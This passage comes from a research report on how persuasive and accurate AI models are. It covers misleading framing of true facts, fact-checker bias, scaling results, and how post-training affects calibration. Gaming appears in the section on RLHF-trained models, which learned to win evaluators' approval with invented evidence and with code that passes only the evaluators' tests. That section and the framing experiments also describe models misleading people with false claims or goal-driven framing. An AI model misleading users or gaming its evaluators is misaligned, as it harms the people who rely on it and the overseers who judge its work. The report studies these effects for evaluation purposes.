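People's earnings depended on correct answers, so a misleading persuader also cost them money, though Liu and colleagues report the effect on their answers rather than the amount they lost.

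The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of questions on which the persuader would have to argue for the right answer to leave people no worse off than on their own. With Claude, people gained 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lost 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one, so the share is 15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1), or about 55%. DeepSeek's figure is higher partly because its quiz had different questions. People got more of them right without help, so good advice had less room to improve their scores.

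An assigned lie may not persuade as well as an honest mistake. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some advisers were people who had answered the questions themselves. They persuaded listeners of a false answer 43% of the time when they had believed it and 26% of the time when they hadn't. The evidence is borderline, and models may not reveal their disbelief as people do. If they do, tests with assigned sides will underestimate the harm from ordinary hallucinations, which is a good reason to run both designs.

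The length of the test also affects the result. Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than the humans and lost about a point with each question, mostly when arguing for wrong answers. A ten-question average therefore understates how persuasive Claude is to someone who has just started talking to it.

### True facts that give a false impression

Checking every claim a model makes doesn't establish that its conclusion is sound. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of their first three experiments. Those that promoted a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Selecting suggestive facts or leaving out their context can mislead people without any false statements. This is called paltering.

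Making more false claims didn't reliably make a model more persuasive either. In the fourth experiment, 41% of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made for the theories were false, and it raised belief by 23.2 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, 89% were false and belief rose by 16.1 points. A test that reported only the share of false claims would make Claude look much safer than Gemini.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) isolated misleading presentation by giving 12 models a fixed set of true facts. In each of 160 invented scenarios, a model summarised three facts in favour of a decision and three against it for the person deciding. One instruction was neutral, and the other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment.

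The models included at least 98.5% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts under either instruction, so a check for missing facts would have found very little. But the goal changed the order of the facts, raising the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one by about 11 percentage points on average. All 12 models also described the facts in terms that better suited the goal. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small. The effects were strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones, so a clean result in one field is little evidence that a model would do as well in another.

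These scores describe only the texts, and a small change in order may not change anyone's mind. To test whether it does, researchers can give some listeners the neutral summary and others the one written with a goal, then ask both groups about the decision and the separate facts. If every fact is true but the groups reach different conclusions, the presentation caused the difference.

### When the fact-checker is wrong

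Most studies of long conversations use automated fact-checking because checking tens of thousands of claims by hand is impractical. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reuses a procedure that searches the web and scores each claim from 0 to 100. In an earlier validation, the procedure's results correlated with the judgments of two professional fact-checkers at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy.

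Those correlations are good, but a correlation can't reveal a constant bias. A checker that scored everything ten points too low would correlate just as well. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, found that its AI judge was more reliable when it confirmed claims than when it called them false, and that it rejected some claims that experts accepted.

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If 5% of one persuader's claims are false, the checker will reject 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5% of them. If 20% of another persuader's claims are false, the checker will reject 24%. The second persuader makes false claims four times as often as the first, but its rejection rate is less than twice as high. An evaluator who has people check a sample of both accepted and rejected claims can estimate the checker's two error rates and correct for them. In this example,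 the evaluator would subtract 10 percentage points from the rejection rate and divide the result by 0.7.

That correction works only if the checker treats all persuaders alike. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that some systems built for encyclopaedic claims often labelled informal paraphrases of scientific findings as lacking enough evidence. In a comparison between people and chatbots, such a checker could give people lower scores for writing casually. The hand-checked sample should therefore include each kind of persuader.

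The cut-off between true and false also varies. Costello and colleagues count a claim as false if it scores below 40, whereas *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counts it as accurate only if it scores above 50. A claim scored 45 would not count as false in the first study or as accurate in the second. The results should also include the date of the check, because the checker relies on what is on the web that day.

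Sometimes no checker could be right, because the experts disagree. In *NewsBench*, their agreement on whether claims were supported was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ on how many states "most" requires. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* sorts apparent failures into errors by the checker, mistakes in the answer key and debatable cases. The scheme is sensible, but two Claude models did the sorting, and people should do it when a result depends on it.

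Evaluators can keep debatable claims in a separate category and show how the results change when those claims are counted as true or as false. Some questions, such as whether a country should raise a tax, have no answer key, so overtrust and listeners' Brier scores are undefined for them. A test can still measure how far the model moves opinion in each direction and how accurate its supporting claims are.

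### Averages across conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues found that groups of conversations with a higher density of claims tended to be more persuasive, and this link was about equally strong among human persuaders and among versions of the AI. But a relationship between groups can differ or even reverse within them, so the finding doesn't show that adding a claim to a conversation will persuade the listener more.

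A brief prompt might produce about 10 claims per conversation and move opinion by 6 points, while a detailed one produces 30 claims and moves it by 12. Under either prompt, the longest conversations may be those with stubborn listeners, who keep objecting and draw out more claims. In that case, the prompt that produces more claims is more persuasive overall, but under each prompt, the conversations with more claims are less persuasive. Jones and colleagues saw a hint of this in their second experiment, where conversations with more messages were slightly less likely to persuade.

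The same mistake can make false claims look persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive but less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. The instruction could have caused both changes by making the model produce more claims, some of which it had to invent, even if the invented ones persuaded nobody. To test whether false claims persuade people, an experimenter would have to randomly vary the share of claims that are false while keeping the total number of claims the same.

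### What to report

A single score makes models easy to rank, but can hide the part that needs fixing. Giannouris and colleagues treat their five measures of distortion as the main result and use the average only as a summary. For example, DeepSeek v4 put favourable facts first more often when given a goal, but devoted slightly less of its text to them. The second change partly offset the first, so its average distortion was lower than its ordering and framing alone would suggest.

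A report on a joint test should give these results separately, with margins of error that allow for differences between both questions and listeners:

- accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions, each as a share of all questions
- the calibration and discrimination of stated confidence
- how abstention changes with the stakes
- listeners' belief before and after, separately for right and wrong answers, with the control group's change
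- overtrust, listeners' discrimination and their Brier scores before and after
- the effect of arguing for the true and for the false side, and how often the model argued the side it was given
- the accuracy of its claims, with the fact-checker's error rates

The prompts, the starting beliefs and whether listeners got feedback belong beside the results, because each can change them substantially.

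A buyer who insists on one number could reasonably use the listeners' Brier score before the conversation minus their score afterwards. This "belief gain" is not an established measure. It is positive when the model leaves people closer to the truth. In the invented example, it is 0.045 at 70% accuracy and −0.013 at 60%.

But models with opposite problems can have nearly the same belief gain. A more timid model might be right 60% of the time and leave listeners 58% sure of its right answers and 50% sure of its wrong ones. Its belief gain would be 0.044, almost the same as that of the persuasive model with 70% accuracy. Listeners trust the persuasive model 10.8 points too much and the timid one 5.2 points too little, so the persuasive model should sound less certain and the timid one more certain.

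## Comparing models of different sizes

To test whether capability itself widens the gap, researchers need models that differ in size but not in post-training. Ordinary rankings don't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-6.2 Astra and an open model with a billion parameters differ in many other ways.

A fair comparison requires a family of models in several sizes from one developer, identical post-training for every size, and random assignment of listeners to models. The models also need to span a wide range of computation because the effect of size is small. If persuasion rises by 2 points with each tenfold increase in computation, doubling the computation adds only 0.6 points, and an experiment would need thousands of conversations with each model to detect that.

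The number of parameters is a poor measure of scale when the amount of training text differs. A common estimate of pretraining computation is 6 × parameters × tokens of text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 on 4 trillion. By this estimate, training the two took almost the same amount of computation, although the Qwen model has four times as many parameters.

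### When only size changes

The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025). In three experiments, British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average. The study had 42,357 different participants, and the usual figure of 76,977 counts people again if they joined a second experiment. An automated checker scored 466,769 of the models' factual claims out of 100, and the study counted those above 50 as accurate.

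For the size comparison, the researchers gave ten open models the same post-training, based on 100,000 general conversations that had nothing to do with persuasion. These are the results from the first experiment:

| Model | Computation (smallest = 1) | Persuasive effect, in points | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | 4 | 1.7 | 51% |
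| Qwen, 4 billion | 8 | 3.1 | 56% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 23 | 5.4 | 67% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 47 | 4.9 | 71% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 107 | 7.4 | 71% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 180 | 6.3 | 74% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 100 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 875 | 8.0 | 73% |
| Llama, 405 billion | 5,063 | 8.7 | 74% |

Bigger models were more persuasive and more accurate. Across these models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 1.8-point increase in persuasion (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3) and a 5-percentage-point increase in the share of claims that were accurate (2.3 to 7.8). When Hackenburg and colleagues also included the commercial models, the increase in persuasion was 1.6 points.

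Accuracy rose by an average of 5 points with each tenfold increase in computation, but nearly all the improvement came among the smaller models. It rose by 26 points between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, a fiftyfold increase in computation added only about 5 points of accuracy, while the persuasive effect grew by two thirds. When the second experiment tested those two sizes again, the larger one was about 2 points more persuasive and 6 points more accurate. The next tenfold increase may therefore not bring another 5 points of accuracy.

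Of the people assigned to the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 10.6% left before giving a final rating, compared with 3.1% of the control group. Counting everyone who left as having kept their original view doesn't change the 1.8-point trend. The accuracy figures leave out conversations in which the model made no checkable claim, which made up about a third of the conversations in the first experiment.

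### Why commercial models don't fit the pattern

Companies don't publish the size of their leading models, so researchers rely on outside estimates. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, is based on remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times the computation of GPT-4. Each company also uses its own undisclosed post-training, which changes from one model to the next. If a newer, larger model is more persuasive, the cause could be its size or its post-training.

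Among the commercial models and others with their developers' own post-training, neither trend was reliable. A tenfold increase in computation went with 0.3 points more persuasion (−1.2 to 1.9) and 2.6 percentage points fewer accurate claims (−9.8 to 4.5). These ranges are too wide to show that size has stopped mattering, but they do show that the size of a commercial model is little help in predicting either result. The four models in the third experiment illustrate this:

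| Model | Estimated computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect, in points | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 | 89% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 81% |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 9.1 | 69% |

xAI's Grok 3 was probably the largest of the four models, but it was the least accurate and was only slightly more persuasive than the older GPT-4o.

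The two versions of GPT-4o are the most informative pair, because they are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, reports that the difference in persuasion exceeds what a hundredfold increase in computation would bring. The predicted gain from such an increase is 3.2 points, which is below 3.5, but the 3.5-point figure includes conversations in which a second model helped to choose the replies. Between the two versions as OpenAI released them, the difference was 3.15 points, about the same as the prediction. The safer conclusion is that one round of post-training changed persuasion by about twice as much as a tenfold increase in computation would.

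Evaluators should compare accuracy only within one experiment, because the same model can score differently in another. The checker rated 70% of GPT-4.5's claims accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third. The August version of GPT-4o also scored 9 points higher in the third. The much older GPT-3.5 scored 83% in the second experiment, 13 points above GPT-4.5, and that comparison is sound in this respect because both figures come from the same experiment. Comparing GPT-3.5's 83% with GPT-4.5's 81% from the third would have made the two models look almost equally accurate.

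### Facts on demand

Instructions had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in size. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing" (drawing out the listener's views before arguing). The prompt asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring the argument to the listener's own views and background added only about 0.4 points.

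The prompt for facts, or information prompt, also lowered accuracy, as the last section mentioned for one version of GPT-4o. The table compares it with the other seven prompts combined, in the third experiment:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
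| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok 3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

For the March version of GPT-4o, that works out to roughly 2 inaccurate claims per conversation with the other prompts and 10 or 11 with the information prompt, about five times as many. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 7 to 17.

AISI suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material. In the table, accuracy fell least for the model that made the fewest claims and furthest for the one that made the most, which fits this explanation. The table also shows that more claims don't guarantee more persuasion. Under the information prompt, Grok 3 made over 50% more claims than GPT-4.5 but was clearly less persuasive. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the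 variation in persuasive effect, so other features of the conversation could account for more than half.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open Llama models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

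The gain was largest for the smallest model. Llama with 8 billion parameters went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which put it level with the August version of GPT-4o. Using the 405-billion-parameter Llama instead, with about fifty times the computation, raised the effect only to 7.6. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the manuscript of the Science article, concludes that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. However, the reward model that chose among the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, so the result doesn't show that the whole system could run on a laptop.

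For the commercial models, choosing replies this way added only 0.6 points on average. Their candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

The researchers then estimated what somebody could achieve by combining model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to predict which conditions would be most persuasive, and measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations it ranked highest:

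| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, all listeners | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Persuasive effect, listeners who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The July 2025 preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gives 29.7% for the last figure and 22.1 for the number of claims, and news reports still quote these numbers. Someone who built such a system only to persuade people would also get one that makes about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, even if they never asked it to say anything false.

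### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested in two ways whether the inaccurate claims persuaded people or were only a by-product of making more claims. Both results suggest they were a by-product.

In one test, researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, and if anything slightly less (−0.7 points, plausible range −1.7 to 0.3). But the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 points, or roughly one more inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations, given about nine claims per conversation under the information prompt. Such a small change could hardly have moved opinion measurably, so this test is weak evidence either way.

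In the other, more informative test, the researchers compared all the conditions in each experiment and found that inaccurate claims never predicted persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, one more accurate claim per conversation was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and one more inaccurate claim with about 0.01. In the second, the figures were 0.49 and 0.14. On these estimates, a persuader who left out false claims would lose little.

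These are still comparisons between averages, and the conditions with more false claims may have been less persuasive for other reasons. In the first experiment, the estimated association between false claims and persuasion was strongly negative, probably because the tiny Qwen models made the most errors and argued worst. In the later contest between AI and debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which suggests a positive association between false claims and persuasion.

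An increase in persuasiveness or accuracy doesn't have to reduce the other. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same.

### Single messages

After an earlier experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) predicted that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, they had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The open models all had the same post-training. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points.

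Persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase. Returns therefore diminish as models grow. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters takes 63 billion more, and getting the same gain again takes another 630 billion. The same is true of the straight lines in the 2025 study, where the gain also comes per tenfold increase. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models in the test, were not detectably more persuasive than Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

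The researchers also examined why larger models did better. They scored each model on whether its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models with low scores persuaded nobody, and once the researchers controlled for these scores, size no longer made a detectable difference. Emotional language, moral language and message length did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Since the leading models already had perfect scores, Hackenburg and colleagues expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon.

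That explanation fits well with the 2025 study's result for the smallest Qwen model, which had almost no effect. It fits the Llama results less well, because the model with 8 billion parameters can presumably stay on topic, yet the one with 405 billion was 3.5 points more persuasive. Conversation gives a larger model more ways to persuade, such as answering objections and supplying further facts.

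The advantage of conversation over a single message may not last, though. In the 2025 study, talking with GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points, while reading a single message from it moved opinion by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points.

### Calibration at different sizes

A larger model might also be better at signalling doubt, a part of the gap that persuasion and accurate claims don't cover. Kadavath and others suggested in 2022 that it would be, and Xia and colleagues note that several later studies also found larger models better calibrated. When Xia and colleagues tested how well confidence holds up when the wording changes, they found a mild improvement with size that was often inconsistent across models and methods.

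Post-training can also obscure the effect of size. In their review of earlier work, Miao and Ungar note that instruction tuning and learning from human ratings push stated confidence towards the top of the scale. A larger model that received more of both could therefore look worse calibrated for reasons unrelated to its size.

A newer comparison shows why calibration tends to improve with size, and the reason is less encouraging than the improvement. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 open models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. One test consisted of school science questions. The other was TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. These are the TruthfulQA results for the Qwen2.5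 family:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22% | 63 points | 0.48 |
| 1.5 billion | 43% | 41 points | 0.50 |
| 3 billion | 59% | 39 points | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 69% | 21 points | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 79% | 13 points | 0.63 |

Calibration error fell by 50 points because the larger models were more accurate, while stated confidence hardly changed. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved much less, and was no better than chance in the two smallest models. Larger models also state near-maximum confidence, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work that found stated confidence uninformative in seven leading models.

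A fixed test can make a model look better calibrated just because it knows more. Suppose two models always state 90% confidence, and one answers 50% of the questions correctly while the other answers 85% correctly. Their calibration errors are 40 and 5 points. If the second model were given harder questions and answered only 50% correctly, its error would also be 40 points. To find out whether size improves a model's judgement of its own answers, evaluators should give each model a set of questions chosen so that all the models have about the same accuracy.

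Shen's results allow a rough comparison of models of different sizes at similar accuracy. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion both answered 67% of questions correctly, Gemma on TruthfulQA and Qwen on the science questions. Gemma, with eight times as many parameters, was slightly more overconfident, with a calibration error of 26 points against Qwen's 21. In another pair, the larger model had the smaller error, with Qwen2.5 at 14 billion parameters off by 13 points at 79% accuracy on TruthfulQA and the 3-billion version off by 23 points at 75% on the science questions. The tests differ, so neither pair is conclusive, but together they give no sign that calibration steadily improves with size.

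Small models' confidence can also be harder to correct afterwards. Temperature scaling, a standard method, converts each confidence *c* to its log-odds, ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), divides by a positive constant, and converts back. Confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, which stay positive after the division, so the corrected confidence is also above 50%. A model that always states more than 50% confidence but gets only 22% of answers right will therefore still be at least 28 points too confident on average. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test came within about a point of this kind of limit. Adding a second constant, which can move the confidence below 50%, cut the smallest Qwen model's error on TruthfulQA to 6 points.

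Shen also found an error in the test that would have distorted any comparison by size. In the version of TruthfulQA used, the correct option was always first, so a model that knew nothing but tended to answer "A" would have scored very well. Weak models are the most likely to have this habit. Shen shuffled the options before running the models. It is worth checking for this error before plotting results against size, because it inflates the scores of small models.

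### Abstaining by size

Better accuracy and slightly better discrimination do make larger models easier to use safely with a rule for abstaining. Shen set a confidence threshold for each model, below which a person would answer instead. The threshold had to guarantee, with 95% certainty, that no more than 20% of the answers above it would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations passed:

| Model and test | Questions the model answered | Wrong answers among them |
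|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first two cases, the model was accurate enough to pass while answering nearly every question, so the threshold had little effect. It made a substantial difference only in the third case, where it lowered the error rate from about 21% to 14% by sending more than half the questions to a person. No combination passed with a limit of 10%, partly because Shen had only 200 questions per test for setting the thresholds, and a stricter guarantee requires more.

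This abstention is imposed from outside, so it doesn't show whether larger models are more likely to say "I don't know" on their own. That depends heavily on what their developers reward. MiniCPM5-1B declined to answer almost every question it didn't know the answer to, while Claude Fable 5.1 guessed on most of the ones it didn't know, but this difference shouldn't be attributed to size.

### Do the curves diverge?

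Increasing size alone doesn't seem to make models more persuasive without also making them more accurate. With post-training held constant, larger models were better at both, which is evidence against the strong form of the view that capability widens the gap. But above about 8 billion parameters, persuasiveness grew faster than accuracy in relative terms.

Multiplying the persuasive effect by the share of inaccurate claims gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect comes from false claims, assuming every claim persuades equally. This estimate rose from 1.6 to 2.3 points between Llama with 8 billion parameters and Llama with 405 billion in the first experiment, and from 1.7 to 1.9 in the second. It rose from 1.0 to 2.8 between the two versions of GPT-4o. A fiftyfold increase in computation therefore added less than a single change in post-training. All these estimates are probably too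 high if false claims persuade less than true ones.

None of these results measure overtrust directly. The political positions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so the study can't show whether larger models lead people to believe more false answers. The calibration results come from different and much smaller models. Testing whether overtrust grows with size would require running the joint test described earlier on every model size in one family.

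The newest models in the 2025 study date from that spring, so its curves don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. These models have AA-Omniscience scores, but that test consists of one-line factual questions, with no listeners to persuade. Later persuasion experiments checked the claims of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but didn't compare different sizes of either model with the same post-training. Only the developer of a commercial model could make that comparison, because outsiders can't retrain it. The developer could give a small and a large version identical post-training and test both on the same listeners before release.

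## How training widens or narrows the gap

The two versions of GPT-4o compared in the last section show that post-training can widen the gap. OpenAI has not said what it changed between them, so the comparison does not show which part of post-training was responsible.

A developer can find out whether a stage of training widens or narrows the gap by saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, before and after that stage and running the joint test on both. The evaluator uses the same questions and instructions for both checkpoints and randomly assigns each listener to one without telling them which. Any difference larger than chance would produce then comes from that stage.

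Changes in accuracy complicate comparisons between checkpoints. If a training stage raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the remaining wrong answers will tend to be on harder questions, where listeners are easier to fool. Belief in wrong answers could therefore rise even if the model's style stayed the same. To account for this, the evaluator should compare belief in wrong answers only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong. Training a third copy of the model on the same material, without the part suspected of causing the change, also helps because further training of any kind can change a model.

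### How raters' taste becomes a model's style

Learning from human ratings usually has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, often quickly and without an answer key. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering to their own views.
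2. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. If people choose assured answers slightly more often, the reward model will score assured answers slightly higher, as the five that Fein and colleagues tested did.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

The third step can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose people who see a plain and a hedged version of the same answer choose the plain one 60% of the time. In the usual method, the reward model's scores for the two versions will differ by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If training runs all the way to its optimum, it multiplies the odds of a plain answer by

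exp(0.41 ÷ β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58. A model that used to hedge half its answers would then hedge fewer than 2 in 100, although 40% of the raters' choices favoured the hedge. In practice, developers stop before the optimum, and raters also reward other qualities, including accuracy when they can recognise it.

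### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of checkpoints. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error of GPT-4's probabilities rose from about 1 point before post-training to about 7 points after. The model's knowledge hardly changed. Its average score on a range of exams was 73.7% before learning from human ratings and 74.0% afterwards.

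Post-training also improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The pretrained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did much better. So the same training can improve a model's answers and worsen its estimates of how often they are right.

The calibration chart measures token probabilities, so it is weaker evidence about what users see. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated when asked was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a standard correction to those probabilities. Post-training may have harmed the calibration of stated confidence less than the chart suggests.

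The GPT-4 chart also doesn't show that human ratings caused the damage, because it compares only the start and end of post-training. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and learning from ratings comes later. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured calibration after each stage and found that instruction tuning harmed it significantly, while three rounds of learning from ratings did little further harm.

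Comparable evidence on the leading models of 2026 is hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued in September that post-training still makes calibration worse, but they rely on the GPT-4 report for the basic comparison of calibration before and after post-training. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 without access to the pretrained checkpoints.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

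Calibration charts don't measure how convincing people find a model's answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two open models, each with about seven billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs.

For each passage question, the model chose one of two options and argued for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know which checkpoint had produced each output.

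The researchers trained the passage model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on pairs of answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

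| Before → after training | Passages, reward from similar judgements | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After one version of the training, people choosing between two options picked the wrong one more than half the time. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that both checkpoints got wrong, so harder questions don't explain the increase. Laziness among the students doesn't explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

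Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. The models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Training seems to have changed the model's arguments more than the assertiveness of its wording. In one example, about whether open-access publishing would bring publishers more money, both checkpoints began with "I think Answer B is right". The earlier one continued with general reasoning, while the trained one gave invented statistical evidence, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. That fits the persuasion experiments, in which factual claims seemed to matter more than emphatic words. The trained model's programs were harder to read but good at passing the evaluators' tests. One passed every test its evaluator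 wrote but only 27% of the official tests, while the earlier checkpoint's program passed 58% of the official tests.

The models were small and are now old, the evaluators had only minutes, and the programming result comes from a stand-in for human ratings. But the passage results are direct evidence that ordinary rating-based training can widen the gap, because evaluators' belief in wrong answers rose by about 24 points with almost no gain in accuracy.

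### Rewards for being right

Scoring answers against an answer key instead of using human raters keeps the raters' preference for confident answers from influencing training. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check each answer and give the model 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. But the reward is the same whether the model was sure or doubtful, so it doesn't discourage confident mistakes any more than doubtful ones.

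Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, published in March, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems in this way. Its average token-based confidence rose from about 88% to over 98% during training. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, with confidence measured in two ways:

| Before → after training | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
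|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% → 60% | 46% → 57% |
| Expected calibration error | 31 → 25 points | 44 → 37 points |
| Overconfidence | 31 → 36 points | 43 → 36 points |
| AUROC | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

The overconfidence measure uses only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, it could never exceed the calibration error, but in the table it sometimes does, so they presumably averaged over only the answers in those bins. The 98% figure doesn't fit the reported calibration errors either, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

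The paper's claim that such training increases overconfidence holds for the token probabilities. For stated confidence, both error measures improved because the model got more answers right. Token probabilities and stated confidence both became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and after training, stated confidence did so barely better than chance.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it more confident, even though the reward doesn't measure confidence. Suppose a model solves a training problem in 60% of its attempts. Its average reward rises as it shifts probability to correct solutions, until they have all of it. This is desirable on the training problem, but the model can also learn to concentrate its probability on one solution to a new problem, and that solution may be wrong.

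A policy that spreads its probability over several correct solutions can earn the same reward as one that puts it all on a single correct solution, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they say that the best policy always puts all its probability on one response. The argument about overconfidence holds without that claim, because in either case the reward doesn't encourage the model to allow for being wrong.

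### Training a model to be warm

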